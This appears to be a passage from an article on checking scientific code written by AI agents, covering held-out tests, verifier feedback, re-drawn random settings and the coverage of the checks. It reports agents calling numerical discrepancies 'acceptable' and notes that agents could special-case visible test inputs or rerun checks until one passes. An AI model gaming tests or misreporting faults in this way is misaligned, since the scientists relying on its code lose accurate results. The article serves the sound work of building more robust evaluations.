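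For scientific code, it therefore seems reasonable for a person who knows the field to supply the equations, parameter ranges and tolerances, and for a separate agent to turn them into tests. Nobody has measured how much the person adds. The tolerances matter because agents tend to excuse differences. Philip Ewels, who used agents to rewrite a set of quality-control tools for RNA sequencing, found that the agents usually noticed small numerical discrepancies but called them "acceptable" or "scientifically valid".

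### What to hide and what to redraw

In both *Rules to Tools* and the Property-Generated Solver experiments, the final scores came from tests that the agents couldn't run. Without those tests, He and colleagues couldn't have known that half of the wrong programs passed the property checks. A scientist who gives an agent wide checks therefore also needs a separate set that the agent can't run. The gap between visible and held-out tests in SpecBench shows how far off a score on visible tests can be.

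It is less clear how much the agent should be told when it fails a hidden test. Sion and April propose that a verifier return only the failing input, the observed output and the requirement it violates, and keep the test code hidden. The agent can then reproduce the fault but has a harder time tailoring its code to the test. The proposal is sensible, but their experiment compared verifiers, not kinds of feedback. The only figures in this area are from Ahmed and colleagues, whose attempt to hide generated tests from the model had no clear effect in a small sample.

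The SciCode checks used inputs fixed in advance, which both groups could read. An agent could therefore have written special code for those inputs, though Ning and colleagues report no case of this. Drawing new random settings for every run would prevent it, but creates another problem if the agent can run the check as often as it likes.

Suppose a program is wrong over 5% of its parameter space and each run draws 30 new settings. One run misses the fault with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If the agent changes nothing and simply runs the check ten times, the chance that at least one run passes is

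1 − (1 − 0.21)¹⁰ ≈ 91%.

An agent that stops the first time the checks pass will usually leave the fault in place. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the agent may mistake the earlier failures for random noise or make harmless edits between runs.

The remedy is to save every failing setting and require all later versions to pass it as well as the new draws. The agent then can't get rid of a failure by rerunning the check. But it could write a special case for the saved setting, so the scientist still needs a final sample drawn with a seed hidden from the agent. The arithmetic supports this arrangement, but no study has compared fixed, redrawn and saved settings with agents working on scientific code.

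### Testing the checks themselves

If a program passes a set of checks, its author needs to know how likely those checks were to catch an error. Ning and colleagues tested this on the second group of SciCode tasks, for which a model had drafted 21 checks and the team had selected 14. They planted seven faults in working programs, and the intended check caught each one. But the same 14 checks flagged only one of the seven faulty programs that the agents were about to repair.

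The difference arises because each planted fault targeted a relation that one of the checks tested. The experiment showed that the checks worked, but not that they covered the mistakes agents make. Even for faults like the planted ones, catching seven out of seven leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the checks missed 35% of such faults, they would still have a 5% chance of catching all seven.

Faults planted by someone who hasn't seen the checks would be more informative. Old versions of the program that turned out to be wrong are even better, because an agent actually wrote them. Some of the planted faults should appear only in part of the parameter range, like the pendulum error above 1.4 radians.

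The checks should also run on programs that are known to be correct. The 14 SciCode checks passed all 28 of these evaluations, and another eight on programs not used to select them. The HelixForge audit would probably have failed such a test. Unedited sequencing data, downsampled in the same way, contains no inserted mutations, so any imbalance the audit reported at natural mutations would have indicated a fault in the audit.

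A team that tests its checks this way has to judge each failure, and the easiest mistake is to drop every check that fails. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) reports that some test generators keep only the tests that the current program passes, which can discard the tests that expose its faults.
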